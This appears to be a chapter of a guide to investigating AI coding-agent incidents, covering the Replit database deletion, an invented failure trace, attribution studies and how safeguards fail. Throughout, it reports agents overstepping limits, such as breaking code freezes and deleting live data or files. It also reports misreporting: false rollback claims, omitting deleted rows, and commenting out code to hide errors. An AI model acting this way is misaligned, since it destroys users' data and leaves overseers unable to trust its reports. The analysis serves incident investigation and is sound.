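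Lemkin could have worked around Replit's default database setup, but that took technical knowledge, and he had come to Replit to avoid that kind of work. A user on Replit's forum, in *How to get PRODUCTION database?*, recalls that in July 2025 Replit created only a development database, and that the user had to set up a production one with another company, Neon. According to *Jason Lemkin Transforms SaaStr with Replit*, a customer story from Replit, Lemkin picked the platform because its database and hosting were built in. Another forum user, in *Development Database?*, was baffled to find the label "Development Database" above data that real customers were using.

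By Rebholz's dating, Lemkin saw the agent overwrite the database without asking on 13 July, four days before the deletion. He therefore knew the agent could change data, even if he did not know there was only one database. He kept working and later admitted he had made no manual backups. It seems fair to record the access as a platform default that the user kept using after a warning sign. The main repair then falls to Replit, since only Replit could change the default for everyone.

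### What Replit changed

Masad announced the changes on 20 July, and SaaStr says they came within 72 hours of the incident. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), a digest of Replit's blog, lists separate databases, a rollback system that captures the whole project, an agent that consults the documentation before it answers, and plans for a chat-only mode. According to Plushcap's *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*, the separate databases were released first in beta for new apps, with existing apps to follow.

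The platform works quite differently in 2026:

| Change | How it works in 2026 | Effect it would have had in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | The agent edits the development database and can only read a copy of the production one | Protects the records, if they are in the production database |
| Recovery | A rollback covers code and development data; production data has its own restore | None on the deletion, and the rollback worked anyway |
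| Access to documentation | The agent looks up Replit's documents before answering | Might prevent the false claim about rollback |
| Plan mode | The agent drafts a list of tasks before it touches code or data | Prevents the deletion only if Lemkin is using that mode at the time |

According to Replit's current manual, the agent cannot modify the production database. Its changes to the structure of the development database reach production only when the user publishes the app. At that point, Replit flags any changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy of the live system and waits for the user's approval. The user can still edit live data by hand after turning on editing.

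Under the old arrangement, copying an app also copied its database address, so the original and the copy shared one database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases only on 8 June 2026. The protection covers only the production database that Replit manages. Some apps use an outside database whose login the user has stored in the project, and the agent's access to it presumably depends on what that login allows.

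Replit also creates the production database only when the user first publishes an app. Until then, all the data sits in the development database, which the agent may edit. If Lemkin had not yet published, his records on 1,206 executives would be just as exposed today, and he would again depend on the rollback. SaaStr's account assumes that the new design would have isolated his data completely. Masad's use of the word "production" suggests that the app was already published in some form, but it doesn't prove it, because the app had only one database and he could have used the word for it either way.

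Recovery on Replit has become more reliable but more complicated since July 2025, when one rollback apparently restored everything. According to Replit's recovery guide, a rollback now never affects production data. That data has a separate history, which by default lets the user return to any second of the past seven days, though the user can switch it off. After a restore, the user can go further back but not forward again, so anyone investigating a deletion would be wise to look through the read-only history first. If someone has changed the database's login details since the incident, the history from before the change may no longer be viewable.

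Plan mode only partly answers the complaint about freezes. Replit's announcement promised that the mode would make no changes to the "codebase", but that promise didn't mention databases. In Real Python's broader 2026 description of the product, the agent plans before it touches "any code or data". SaaStr pointed out in 2025 that such a mode would let users keep asking questions during a freeze but "wouldn't seem to truly enforce code freezes". That still seems right, because the freeze lasts only until somebody switches back to the ordinary mode.

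### What the fixes imply about the cause

Replit's fixes and Masad's remark about the missing documents are good evidence of how the system was set up in July 2025. By separating the two databases, the company conceded that they had not been separate before, and Masad's remark was an admission against Replit's interest. But this evidence doesn't establish whether each feature of the set-up helped cause the deletion.

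In the statement announcing the fixes, Masad also promised to "conduct a postmortem to determine exactly what happened", NDTV reports. Replit therefore chose its remedies before it had finished investigating. That was sensible, since separate databases would guard against many different commands, but we can infer little from the remedies about which command ran or why.

Replit may also have been working on at least one fix before the deletion. An undated Plushcap summary of a Replit post mentions "dev/prod separation for databases" alongside security scans, which Replit launched in May 2025. If the post dates from that time, it would strengthen the case that Replit knew the shared database was a hazard before Lemkin lost his data, and weaken the idea that Replit introduced the separation because of the incident.

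A component may also have contributed to the failure even if nobody fixed it. Masad's public list contains no change to the model, but Replit did not develop the models it used, and it could add a barrier around the agent much faster than another company could retrain a model. The agent broke another freeze on 20 July, after the deletion and the complaints, so whatever led it to ignore such instructions was still there when Masad announced the new databases.

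### The evidence that is still missing

Replit does not appear to have published the post-mortem that Masad promised. He described what happened in an interview with Fast Company, but that is weaker evidence than logs. Lemkin became a featured Replit customer within about three months, so neither he nor Replit, the two parties who hold the records, has much reason to reopen the matter.

Press reports name the models, but only loosely. The Stack reports a combination of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Heise online reports that by the time of the confession, Lemkin was apparently using Sonnet 4 instead of Opus 4 for cost and performance reasons. The model that wrote the confession may therefore not be the one that ran the command.

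A full trace would show what Lemkin had asked for, whether replit.md and the freeze were in the context, and what the agent did before the database appeared empty. The database log would show when the records disappeared. The project's files from that night would show what `db:push` did and whether the code still matched the tables. The rollback replaced the versions that matter most with an earlier state of the project, so Lemkin or Replit would have needed to save those versions separately.

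## Find the step where the run went wrong

The *harmful step* in a run is the action that did the damage. It is usually easy to find with a trace and a database log, because the log shows when the rows disappeared and the trace shows which tool call was running then. But the agent may have made its first mistake several steps earlier, such as misreading an error message, with each later step following sensibly enough from the one before. An investigator who looks only at the harmful step will miss that earlier mistake.

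An investigator finds an earlier mistake by reading the trace backwards from the harmful step. They first ask what the agent must have assumed for the action to look safe and useful, then find where each assumption entered the trace and whether anything already in the context contradicted it. The search ends at a step that a careful engineer could have taken with the same information. The investigator judges each step only by what the context contained before it.

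It helps to read the trace forwards once before working back from the deletion, because someone who only works backwards can easily overlook a file that the agent never opened. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends reading from the initial request to the final state, because that follows the causal order of the run, and taking open-ended notes. The guide acknowledges that support for this procedure is thin, consisting of one observational study and one practitioners' method, with no controlled evidence that it improves an agent.

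### A worked example

In the invented trace below, a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a Berlin shop's invoicing software. The third column paraphrases the agent's reasoning text.

| Step | What the agent had seen | What it inferred | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request: "The invoice export test fails. Please fix it." | The error message will show the problem | Ran the test |
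| 2 | "12 test invoices created. No time zone set, using UTC. Expected 12 invoices for 1 March, found 0." | The test data is missing | Searched for a script that reloads the data |
| 3 | A file named `reset_db.sh` | This script restores the test data | Opened the file |
| 4 | The script empties every table in the database at `DATABASE_URL`, then loads samples | `DATABASE_URL` is the address of a test database | Checked that the address was set, without printing it |
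| 5 | "DATABASE_URL is set" | The script is safe to run | Ran the script, which emptied the live database |
| 6 | "48,210 rows deleted. Samples loaded." | The reset worked | Ran the test again |
| 7 | The same error as at step 2 | The dates must be the problem | Set the time zone and ran the test again |
| 8 | The test passes | The task is finished | Reported the repair and left out the deleted rows |

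The harm happened at step 5, when the agent ran the script. The script would have done no damage if `DATABASE_URL` had held the address of a test database, as the agent assumed at step 4. Nothing in the context supported that assumption. The agent could have printed the address, but it only checked that the variable was set.

This explains why the agent chose that database, but not why it decided to empty one. That decision goes back to step 2, where the agent concluded that the test data was missing, although the output in its context recorded 12 new invoices. The test found no invoices for 1 March because of the time zone, since midnight on 1 March in Berlin is still February in UTC. The test passed at step 7 once the agent had set the time zone, which confirms this. Running the test at step 1 was reasonable, so the earliest mistake is at step 2.

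The message at step 6, which reports 48,210 deleted rows, can mislead an investigator into thinking the choice at step 5 was reckless. That number entered the context only after the script had run. The agent did have it by step 8, so it is fair to fault the agent for leaving the deletion out of its report. That omission did not cause the loss, but it could delay the recovery.

The second and third columns also separate two kinds of mistake that look alike from the outside. At step 2, the agent had the evidence in its context but drew the wrong conclusion from it, which Ezell and colleagues would call an error of understanding. At step 4, the agent never ran the one command that would have given it the evidence, which they would call an error of observation.

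### Two labelling rules

Someone who reviews hundreds of failures usually wants one main cause for each, so they need a rule for choosing among several mistakes. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) records the earliest supported mistake that explains the later outcome. Wang and colleagues instead record the cause closest to the agent's decision.

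In the invented trace, the earliest-mistake rule picks out the misread test result at step 2, and the closest-cause rule picks out the wrong target, because the agent ran the script against the wrong database. Both labels are correct and both mistakes pass the but-for test, but they lead to different repairs. Reading the test output correctly would have saved the invoices this time, but it wouldn't help if another agent had a good reason to reload the test data and ran the same script. Checking the database's address would protect the invoices in both cases, so the closest cause is the more useful one to fix here.

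Different failures can easily have the same origin. Suppose an agent relies on an outdated notes file, and as a result deletes a folder on Monday and overwrites a server's settings on Tuesday. The immediate causes look unrelated, so you have to trace both incidents back to the earliest mistake to see that they need the same repair.

Neither label covers the fact that a development shell held the address of the live database. Somebody put it there before step 1, so no step in the trace contains that mistake. Any rule that picks out one of the agent's steps will miss it and attribute to the agent a failure that was partly due to the permissions and the environment.

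The same thing could happen with the Replit deletion. If the records were still there when a faulty query returned nothing, the earliest mistake was treating an empty result as an empty database. The closest cause was running the database push during a freeze, which a reviewer could reasonably label as breaking an instruction. Neither label would include the shared database, the best-supported contributing cause. If an earlier action had already emptied the database, the investigator would first have to find that action.

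Feng and colleagues also applied their rule to more ordinary coding work. They gave 12 models the same 61 programming tasks and the same scaffold, and a simulated user added requirements and reported faults along the way. Of the 732 runs, 263 failed, and the team reviewed all of them using the requests, the agent's visible actions, the file changes and the final test results. The most common primary causes were behaviour that did not match the request (70), code that would not build or run (69) and working code that the agent never connected to the part of the program that people use (57).

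These failures are unfinished features, so the shares don't explain why agents destroy data. None of the eight possible causes covers access or permissions either. The team's use of successful runs as evidence is still useful here. On tasks that at least one model had solved, they had direct evidence from running the code for 147 of 155 labels. The other 108 failures came from nine tasks that no model solved, so the reviewers had to infer the cause without a successful run to compare. An investigator can do something similar by looking for earlier sessions in which an agent did the same job without harm. If those sessions also ran `reset_db.sh`, the script itself was probably not what changed.

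*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) labels failures reported on GitHub, where developers share code, by the stage at which the defect entered the run if the evidence shows it, and otherwise by the first visible sign of trouble. This is practical, but it makes the label depend on how much of the record survived. In the invented trace, a reviewer with the reasoning text would label step 2, while a reviewer without it might reasonably label step 3, where the agent opened a reset script that the task did not call for.

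### How far reviewers agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between reviewers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two reviewers agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

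Correcting for chance agreement matters a lot when one answer is much more common than the others. Wang and colleagues had a language model relabel 72 incidents without seeing the existing labels. Its labels matched the existing ones for 66 incidents on whether an attacker was involved, but for only 55 on the root cause. Yet the kappas are similar, at 0.68 and 0.70. Most of the incidents had no attacker, so two reviewers would often agree on that by chance, but they would rarely agree by chance on one of many possible root causes. In the main labelling, by two models from different vendors, agreement was lowest (0.65) on whether a decision by the agent had caused the harm, which is the most important question for separating the model from its surroundings.

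Human reviewers do about as well on this kind of question. Li and colleagues had a second person independently label 150 failures from GitHub. The kappa was 0.71 for whether the fault lay with the agent, with outside conditions or with both. In pilot rounds, before the team tightened its definitions, agreement had been only 0.3 to 0.4. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of how people and agents fail together, reports higher kappas of 0.74 to 0.93 for types of failure in 139 incidents, after more than sixteen rounds of revising the definitions.

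So written definitions help, and an organisation that reviews its own incidents would benefit from having two people label a sample separately before it trusts the totals. But a high kappa only means that the reviewers apply the rule the same way. Two people who follow the closest-cause rule will both label the invented trace "wrong target" and leave out the live address in the development shell.

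### Nine for the model, six for the scaffold

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) is the largest review of harm by coding agents in everyday use. It began with 16,586 issues, which are public reports of faults and requests, from the GitHub pages of 13 coding tools and models. Three language models voted on which issues looked relevant, leaving 789. Three people read those and confirmed 547 as safety failures. They rated 326 of the 547 as high or critical in severity. In 134 of the 547, an agent had carried out a destructive operation, such as deleting files without authorisation.

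They also assigned each failure one or more contributing factors:

| Contributing factor | Failures | Share of 547 | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction prioritisation failure | 244 | 44.6% | The agent drops an explicit restriction while it works on the task |
| Security criticality blindness | 141 | 25.8% | It handles a file of passwords like any other text file |
| Agentic hallucination | 136 | 24.9% | It acts on a state of the system that does not exist |
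| Tool and API misconfiguration | 134 | 24.5% | It adds a library without checking that the server can run it |
| Reward exploitation | 122 | 22.3% | It comments out code so that an error disappears |
| Contextual retrieval failure | 105 | 19.2% | It relies on old notes and does not look at the current files |
| Safety guardrail over-triggering | 15 | 2.7% | It deletes a harmless word filter as offensive content |

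The counts add up to 897, or about 1.6 factors per failure, so even reviewers who had only a user's report often found more than one cause. In one case, an agent relied on a notes file that was eight days old, concluded that a website's login system was broken, and proposed deleting working code to rebuild it. Al Hasan and Biswas use the case to illustrate both hallucination and contextual retrieval failure. In a trace, the old notes would come before the false belief about the login that they led to.

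Most of the factor names describe something the agent did, and the explanations behind them are less certain than the names suggest. The paper attributes dropped restrictions, for instance, to the model's attention favouring the main task, but a user's complaint would look the same if the scaffold had dropped them. No factor covers a login with too much access or a database shared by development and production, so if either caused some of the 134 destructive operations, the table would not show it.

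Two annotators agreed very closely with the first author's labels. After training on 100 issues, they labelled test sets of 30 and 39, with kappas of 0.93 and 1.00. The kappas measure agreement on the paper's categories of failure, not how reliably anyone can distinguish model failures from scaffold failures.

Al Hasan and Biswas tested that separation on a much smaller sample, 15 cases involving the three most common factors, and attributed nine to the model and six to the scaffold. They call the result preliminary because public issue reports rarely include a trace. The sample cannot support a general claim that 60% of failures are the model's fault.

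If the 15 cases were a simple random sample, the 95% Wilson interval for the model's share would run from about 36% to 80%. But they were drawn only from the three most common factors. Those three don't include tool misconfiguration or contextual retrieval failure, both of which the paper links to the scaffold.

The way the team collected its issues also tends to lower the share of scaffold faults. It began with 19 systems and excluded six agent frameworks because their pages mostly contained interface bugs, local environment errors and API problems, not failures of the underlying models. That choice suits a study of model failures, but it removes many of the places where scaffold faults would turn up, so the share found in the remaining issues is a poor guide to coding agents in general. The team kept Claude Code, which is a scaffold around a model, as one of the 13 "model" repositories.

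The reviewers also had only two categories to choose from. "Unauthorised operations" counted as a scaffold fault, although some of these may have been possible only because a user had turned off the approval prompts or supplied a login with too much access.

The proportions change when failures are collected differently. Li and colleagues drew 1,196 failures from 229 GitHub repositories that use language models in multi-step work, and kept those involving outside services and infrastructure. They attributed 51.7% to the agent, 47.5% to conditions outside it and 0.8% to both. Their "agent" is not the same as Al Hasan and Biswas's "model", so the two splits do not contradict each other. Neither split is a base rate. The labelling rules also partly explain the small share attributed to both, since reviewers could use that label only when both sides contributed materially or the evidence did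 not favour either.

### When the evidence is out of the agent's reach

In the invented trace, the agent had enough information to discover both of its mistakes, but the agent studied in *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) often could not get the evidence it needed. While working at a large technology company, Pinto used Claude Code to diagnose faults in a system that sends marketing messages. The study covers eight database incidents over ten days and draws on 27 agent sessions with about 3,000 tool calls. It compares the agent's transcripts, including its reasoning text, with the history of code changes and the deployment records.

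For each wrong diagnosis, Pinto asked whether the evidence against it had been available to the agent. If the agent could not access the evidence, Pinto classified the failure as an access limit. If the agent had the evidence but ignored or misread it, Pinto classified the failure as a reasoning limit. Pinto counted incidents with both problems as mixed.

| Incidents | Number | Limited by access alone | Mixed | Limited by reasoning alone |
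|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause depended on several processes running at once | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Other causes | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the other three incidents, the agent already had everything it needed. In all five that involved simultaneous processes, its first diagnosis was wrong. Databases use locks to stop two processes from changing the same row at once, and a lock can last only moments. The agent could search some logs but could not query the production database. A person had to run each query for it, and by then the lock was often gone. In one case, the application's log had cut off the decisive part of an error message. The full message was in the database server's log, which the agent could not open.

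A single label would be misleading for the mixed incidents. In one, messages were going out too slowly, and the agent proposed six causes, but measurements refuted them all. The real cause was a limit on how many items the system retried at a time. The agent made a reasoning error, because it could have read the limit in a settings file earlier. But only live measurements, which the agent did not have, would have shown that the system was hitting the limit. An investigator with just the transcript might well conclude that the model reasons badly.

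Pinto concludes that access was the most pervasive limit. The counts support that for these eight incidents, but they are a small basis for any wider claim. Pinto directed the agent, selected the incidents from one team's work and categorized them alone. Nobody varied the agent's access to see whether the diagnoses improved. An open-weight DeepSeek model served about 79% of the model calls and Claude Opus about 17%. Pinto did not record which model produced each wrong diagnosis, so a stronger model might have produced fewer wrong diagnoses.

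The study is also about too little access, whereas an agent that deletes a production database had too much. An agent can have both problems at once if its login can empty a table but it can't see what the table is for. Pinto's test is useful in those cases too, because it adds the question of whether, at each step, the agent had seen the evidence, could have looked, or had no way to know. In the invented trace, the agent could have checked the database's address. If the scaffold had hidden the address to protect the password in it, the case against the model would be much weaker.

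### What automated attribution can do

Reading traces takes time, so researchers have tried to automate it with language models. The field took shape in 2025, when Zhang and colleagues introduced the Who&When dataset in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 failed multi-agent runs, and human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. Like most later work, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest one whose error ultimately makes the run fail. This is close to the earliest-mistake rule, so an automated tool that does well by this standard would point to step 2 of the invented trace, not the deletion at step 5.

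Naming the exact step proved difficult. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites the best-known early results, in which accuracy was 25.5% on one part of the dataset and 8.8% on the other. Naming the agent is much easier. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports tests in which GPT-4o read each hand-crafted run in one go and named the right agent in 59.8% of cases, but the right step in only 6.9%. These runs involved 5.7 agents on average and each agent acted many times, so a tool can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models may well do better, so the gap between the two scores is more informative than either score alone.

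"Agent" here means one of several cooperating agents, such as one that plans and another that writes code. It does not mean the model as distinct from the scaffold or the permissions. When there is only one coding agent, as in the invented trace, the responsible agent is already known and only the step is left to find.

Training a model on labelled failures helps it find the step where a run went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter* also cites AgenTracer, a specialist 8-billion-parameter model that beat larger general models on Who&When. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), its developers trained it on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps. Labels written by people are expensive, so the developers of a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, created the mistakes on purpose. According to *ReCast* (2026), they took successful runs, inserted one controlled error into each,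 and kept only the runs that then failed because of it. This gave them 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. These labels are much more reliable than a reviewer's opinion, but a run with one planted error is simpler than most real incidents.

Real runs tend to contain several errors. *CatchBench* (2026) describes a dataset called TRAIL in which people marked 841 errors in 148 traces, some from programming tasks, for an average of between five and six errors per trace. *Structural Baselines Matter* notes that other researchers consider a single labelled step ill-defined because a run can contain several errors. It also points out that the position of the labels can inflate a score. If the marked mistake usually comes near the start of a run, a program that always guesses an early step will do fairly well without reading anything, so it makes sense to compare a method's score with that program's.

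Some evaluations also give credit for near misses. *DeFA* (2026) counts how often a method comes within one or three steps of the marked mistake, as well as exact matches. This is closer to what matters to an investigator, because a tool that narrows a 200-step run to seven steps saves most of the reading. The investigator can then check those steps by hand and later rerun the incident with the suspected step changed.

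No tool can find a cause that its input does not contain. The invented trace shows that `DATABASE_URL` was set, but not who set it, which operations the login allowed or whether anyone had a backup of the 48,210 rows. A tool that reads only the trace can attribute the failure to step 2 or step 5, but it cannot discover that the login should never have been in that shell. An investigator has to supply the credential scopes, permission settings and backup records separately, and current tools probably could not use them. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) removed runs that had failed solely because of an infrastructure error, since the agent was not at fault, and labelled the rest. A tool tested on the remaining runs is therefore never tested on failures caused by the agent's surroundings alone.

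## Check whether each safeguard was enforced or only requested

After a deletion, the user can often point to a rule that should have prevented it, such as a sentence in the chat, a line in a project file or a setting in the scaffold. A *soft instruction*, such as the Replit code freeze, is a rule the model reads and may or may not follow. A *hard control* is a rule that code outside the model enforces, such as a permission check that blocks certain commands. If an agent breaks a soft instruction that was in its context, that counts against the model. If a hard control fails, the fault lies in the scaffold, and the model may never have received the rule.

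An investigator should list every safeguard the user relied on, find the component that had to enforce each one, and test each safeguard on a harmless equivalent of the harmful step. The list should include things the user may not think of as safeguards, such as a backup or the fact that the agent had always asked for permission in the past.

| What the user relied on | What has to enforce it | Harmless test |
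|---|---|---|
| "Show me the list before you delete anything", typed in the chat | The model, if the sentence is still in its context | Ask for a clean-up of dummy files, in a session as long as the original |
| A rule in a project file | The scaffold loads the file, and the model follows it | Add a rule that every reply must start with a certain word, and see whether the word appears |
| A deny rule for a command | The scaffold's permission check | Ask the agent to delete a throwaway branch |
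| An approval prompt | The scaffold displays it, and the user decides | Ask for a harmless command of the same type |
| A sandbox | Usually the operating system | Ask the agent to create an empty file just outside the permitted folder |
| A backup | The backup service | Restore one file to a new folder |

Even a program's developers can be wrong about which component enforces a rule. GitLab's *Governance tool rules (Ai::ToolRule) are not applied to Duo Agent Platform* describes rules that let administrators allow, deny or require approval for each of an agent's tools. The rules had no effect in sessions that users started on their own computers. Developers first suspected the program on the user's computer and, separately, the server that handles AI requests, but tracing the code ruled out both.

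The test has to use the same version and settings as the original run. McKinney explains in *Remove git commands from dangerous command checks* that Codex at one point stopped treating Git commands as dangerous because the check was blocking ordinary work. Explicit checks remained only for `rm`, which deletes files, and `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights. Someone who tested a newer version could wrongly conclude that the older one had no protection against deleting a branch.

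One failed test is usually enough to show that a hard control does not hold, because code normally behaves the same way each time. Testing a soft instruction takes repeated runs. Either kind of test has to be harmless even if the safeguard fails, so it should run on a computer that holds nothing of value. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a test that was run on a computer holding a developer's files, which Claude deleted.

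### Thirty failures from public reports

*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how these safeguards fail. Yan searched the public pages where users report problems with the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The wider of two searches returned 1,161 reports. Yan screened 106 reports and reconstructed 30 episodes, 14 from Claude Code, 12 from Codex and four from Gemini CLI. For each episode, Yan compared the limit the user had relied on with what the software enforced, as far as public evidence could establish it.

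In 17 episodes, the problem was *unclear enforcement*. The control worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered or which component enforced it. One Codex user gave the agent full access and set approval to "never", but a hidden policy for each task still blocked deletions that the user had authorised.

In five episodes, the user treated a *soft instruction as hard*, relying on a request as if it were enforced. A Gemini CLI user told the agent, in effect, to leave recent files alone and to show its list of old ones before deleting anything. The agent deleted thousands of current notes, which had no backup. The instruction had no punctuation, and a commenter pointed out that it could be misread, so Yan treats the case as an ambiguous request with no confirmation step, not as simple disobedience.

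Five more cases involved an *unseen capability*, something the user did not know the agent or tool could do. In one, the address a user had signed in with ended up in ten local commits. Only three were *broken hard controls*, where the user understood the control correctly but it failed.

Yan also recorded the stage at which each safeguard stopped working. Counting the entries in Yan's index gives this table:

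| Stage | Example | Unclear enforcement | Soft instruction | Unseen capability | Broken control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Rules in a subdirectory never load | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Permission | The scaffold lists deny rules but does not apply them | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Interface | A tool's own note looks like an attacker's instruction | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Executor | After a failed move, the agent deletes the source folders | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
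| Saved state | A cached snapshot restores variables that the user had filtered out | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Recovery | A resumed task displays an older history as current | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 17 cases of unclear enforcement are the hardest to attribute because a control can contribute to a failure without being defective. The user might have chosen a different control if the vendor had shown what this one covered. An investigator who looks for a bug in the scaffold will not find one, and may then blame the model or the user by elimination.

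Yan graded the evidence for each mechanism. Twelve episodes rest on the reporter's account alone. In 14, someone else reproduced the problem or a controlled comparison confirmed it. Source code confirmed three more and a maintainer confirmed one, all four in Codex, whose code is public. All five soft-instruction cases are among the twelve that rest on the reporter's account, so the evidence is weakest in the category where people are most likely to blame the model.

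We can't use these counts to estimate how often safeguards fail or to judge which product is safer. Yan deliberately picked well-documented cases and stopped after the 90 highest-ranked reports in the wider search, although each batch of 30 still contained new kinds of technical failure. The 30 episodes come from only 24 technical families. Yan coded all the episodes alone, with an AI assistant proposing codes, and did not carry out a planned second coding of about a fifth of them. The evidence for one of the three broken controls, a schedule that was limited to 17 runs but started 116, is the user's own count.

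### Three prohibitions that failed for different reasons

One developer wrote 14 deny rules in Gemini CLI's policy files to stop it from ever deleting a Git branch, a separate line of work in a code repository. The developer checked that the tool listed all the rules as active, but the agent still deleted a local branch twice. A project contributor reproduced the problem and found that the scaffold had loaded the rules but didn't enforce them for shell commands. The branch was recoverable because a remote copy existed.

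Yan did not locate the defect in the source code. In *Fix(policy): fix commandPrefix matching by preserving spaces and hyphens in regex patterns*, Famous077 suggests a cause for what looks like the same failure. The scaffold turned each rule into a search pattern but added extra characters before spaces and hyphens, so the pattern no longer matched commands such as `git branch -d`. GitHub lists the proposed fix as closed, not merged, so this is one contributor's diagnosis.

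The scaffold applies deny rules in code, and the model may never have seen them. Someone who knew about the rules and read only the transcript would think the model had defied 14 explicit prohibitions. Even if the model never saw the rules, it may have been wrong to delete the branch, depending on what the user had asked for.

A deny rule can also fail because of its location or priority. Gemini CLI's *Policy engine* warns that rules in a project's own policy folder currently have no effect. When several rules match a tool call, Gemini CLI applies the one with the highest priority, so an "allow" rule can outrank a "deny" rule. An investigator should check for both problems before reporting a bug.

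The rules in the Claude Code case never reached the model. A user kept safety rules in files inside project subdirectories, expecting them to apply whenever the agent worked there. Morph's *CLAUDE.md Examples (2026)*, a guide from a software vendor, explains that such files load only when the agent reads something in that folder. According to Yan, a controlled demonstration showed that only the dedicated file-reading tool loads them. The automatic approval mode included an instruction to prefer shell commands, so the agent edited files without loading the rules. One command put an invisible null byte into a text file. The user noticed days later, when Git began treating the file as binary, and by then the backups also contained the damaged version.

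A reviewer with only the transcript and the repository would see clear rules and an agent that broke them. The reviewer would need the saved context to see that the model never received the rules. Even if the rules had loaded, they might not have protected the file, because the model can fail to follow instructions. Anthropic warns that rule files of more than 200 lines "may reduce adherence". A general rule about safe editing also might not have prevented a stray null byte.

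The OpenClaw assistant that deleted emails after compaction had received its instruction but then lost it. Its user, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described the incident on X in February 2026. Yue said the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was large enough to trigger compaction. Yue could not stop the deletions from a phone and had to run to the computer.

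The model can seem to have ignored an instruction that the chat history still shows but compaction removed from the model's context. To check, the investigator needs the context that the scaffold sent just before the first deletion. A harmless test, like the one on the small inbox, can also mislead because a short session never triggers compaction.

Claude Code rereads the main rule file from disk after compaction, according to Morph. Moving "do not delete" from the chat into that file would therefore keep the instruction in context, but the model could still disobey it.

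### The 48,000 files behind the folder links

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on Windows in 103 seconds. The press accounts go back to one Reddit post, which is no longer available. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed the size of the loss. The developer's own analysis points to a bug in a script, although TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes the agent as "going rogue".

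The developer had asked the agent to copy files, correct and test the copies, and leave the live environment alone, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). Ten of the eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the test copy, known as the mirror. Antipov reports that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 *junctions*, which look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the live project. The agent's script followed them and deleted the project's files. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror.

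Windows seems to have worked as designed, since a program that opens a junction should reach the folder it points to. MITRE warns in its public catalogue of software weaknesses that junctions can lead a program to files outside the location its developer intended. The tool that ran the script probably didn't cause the deletions either, because the script's own log accounts for them. That leaves the script, and therefore the model that wrote it, as the likely cause.

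Conventional software has had similar faults. In *Project.delete and Windows 10 fall edition*, a user of the build tool Gradle reports that its delete function emptied folders behind directory links, even though it was not supposed to follow them by default. In *Re*, Ardill (2017) suspected Git's handling of junctions after a user complained that its clean-up command had deleted files it should have kept. Slight Future explains that the standard `rm` command, by contrast, removes a symbolic link without affecting its target.

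How far the model was at fault therefore depends partly on how the script deleted files. If it called a library function documented as not following links, the fault lies partly in the library. A log that counts every file suggests that the script went through the folders itself, which would put the mistake in the agent's own code. An investigator could settle this by running the saved script on an otherwise empty computer, using a dummy folder that contains a junction to another dummy folder.

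The model was probably not the only cause. The test copy was full of links to live files, so it was not really separate from them. Claude Code's built-in sandbox might have kept the script away from the live files, but Antipov notes that it does not work on Windows without WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. Recovery was much harder because the script also destroyed the file contents stored in the local Git history, and the developer had no current remote copy.

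Sometimes the error arises between the agent's command and the operating system. In *[Windows] Agent Shell*, a user of the coding tool Cursor describes an agent that tried to delete one folder but deleted files across the whole drive. According to the user, the path ended in a backslash just before the closing quotation mark, and Windows read both characters as part of the path, so the command no longer named the intended folder. The agent then saw errors about files outside that folder and treated them as a harmless clean-up failure, which was a separate mistake by the model.

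### Approval prompts and what replaces them

An approval prompt is partly a hard control, because code stops the agent until the user answers. Whether the prompt then prevents a harmful action depends on the user's attention. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But people who approve nearly everything tend to stop reading closely, which engineers call approval fatigue.

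Some approval prompts are hard to judge even for an attentive user. Docker describes an agent that ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three names are project folders, but the last stands for the user's entire home directory. A prompt for `make test`, or for a script the agent has just written, gives the user even less information. An investigator who learns that the user approved a command should therefore also find out what the prompt displayed, whether that was enough to reveal the danger, and how many other prompts the user had answered in that session.

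None of the 30 reports that Yan studied describes a user who noticed the problem before the action began. In 16, the user noticed only after damage had occurred. A user who refuses a dangerous command in time has little reason to file a report, so these reports don't show that approval prompts never work.

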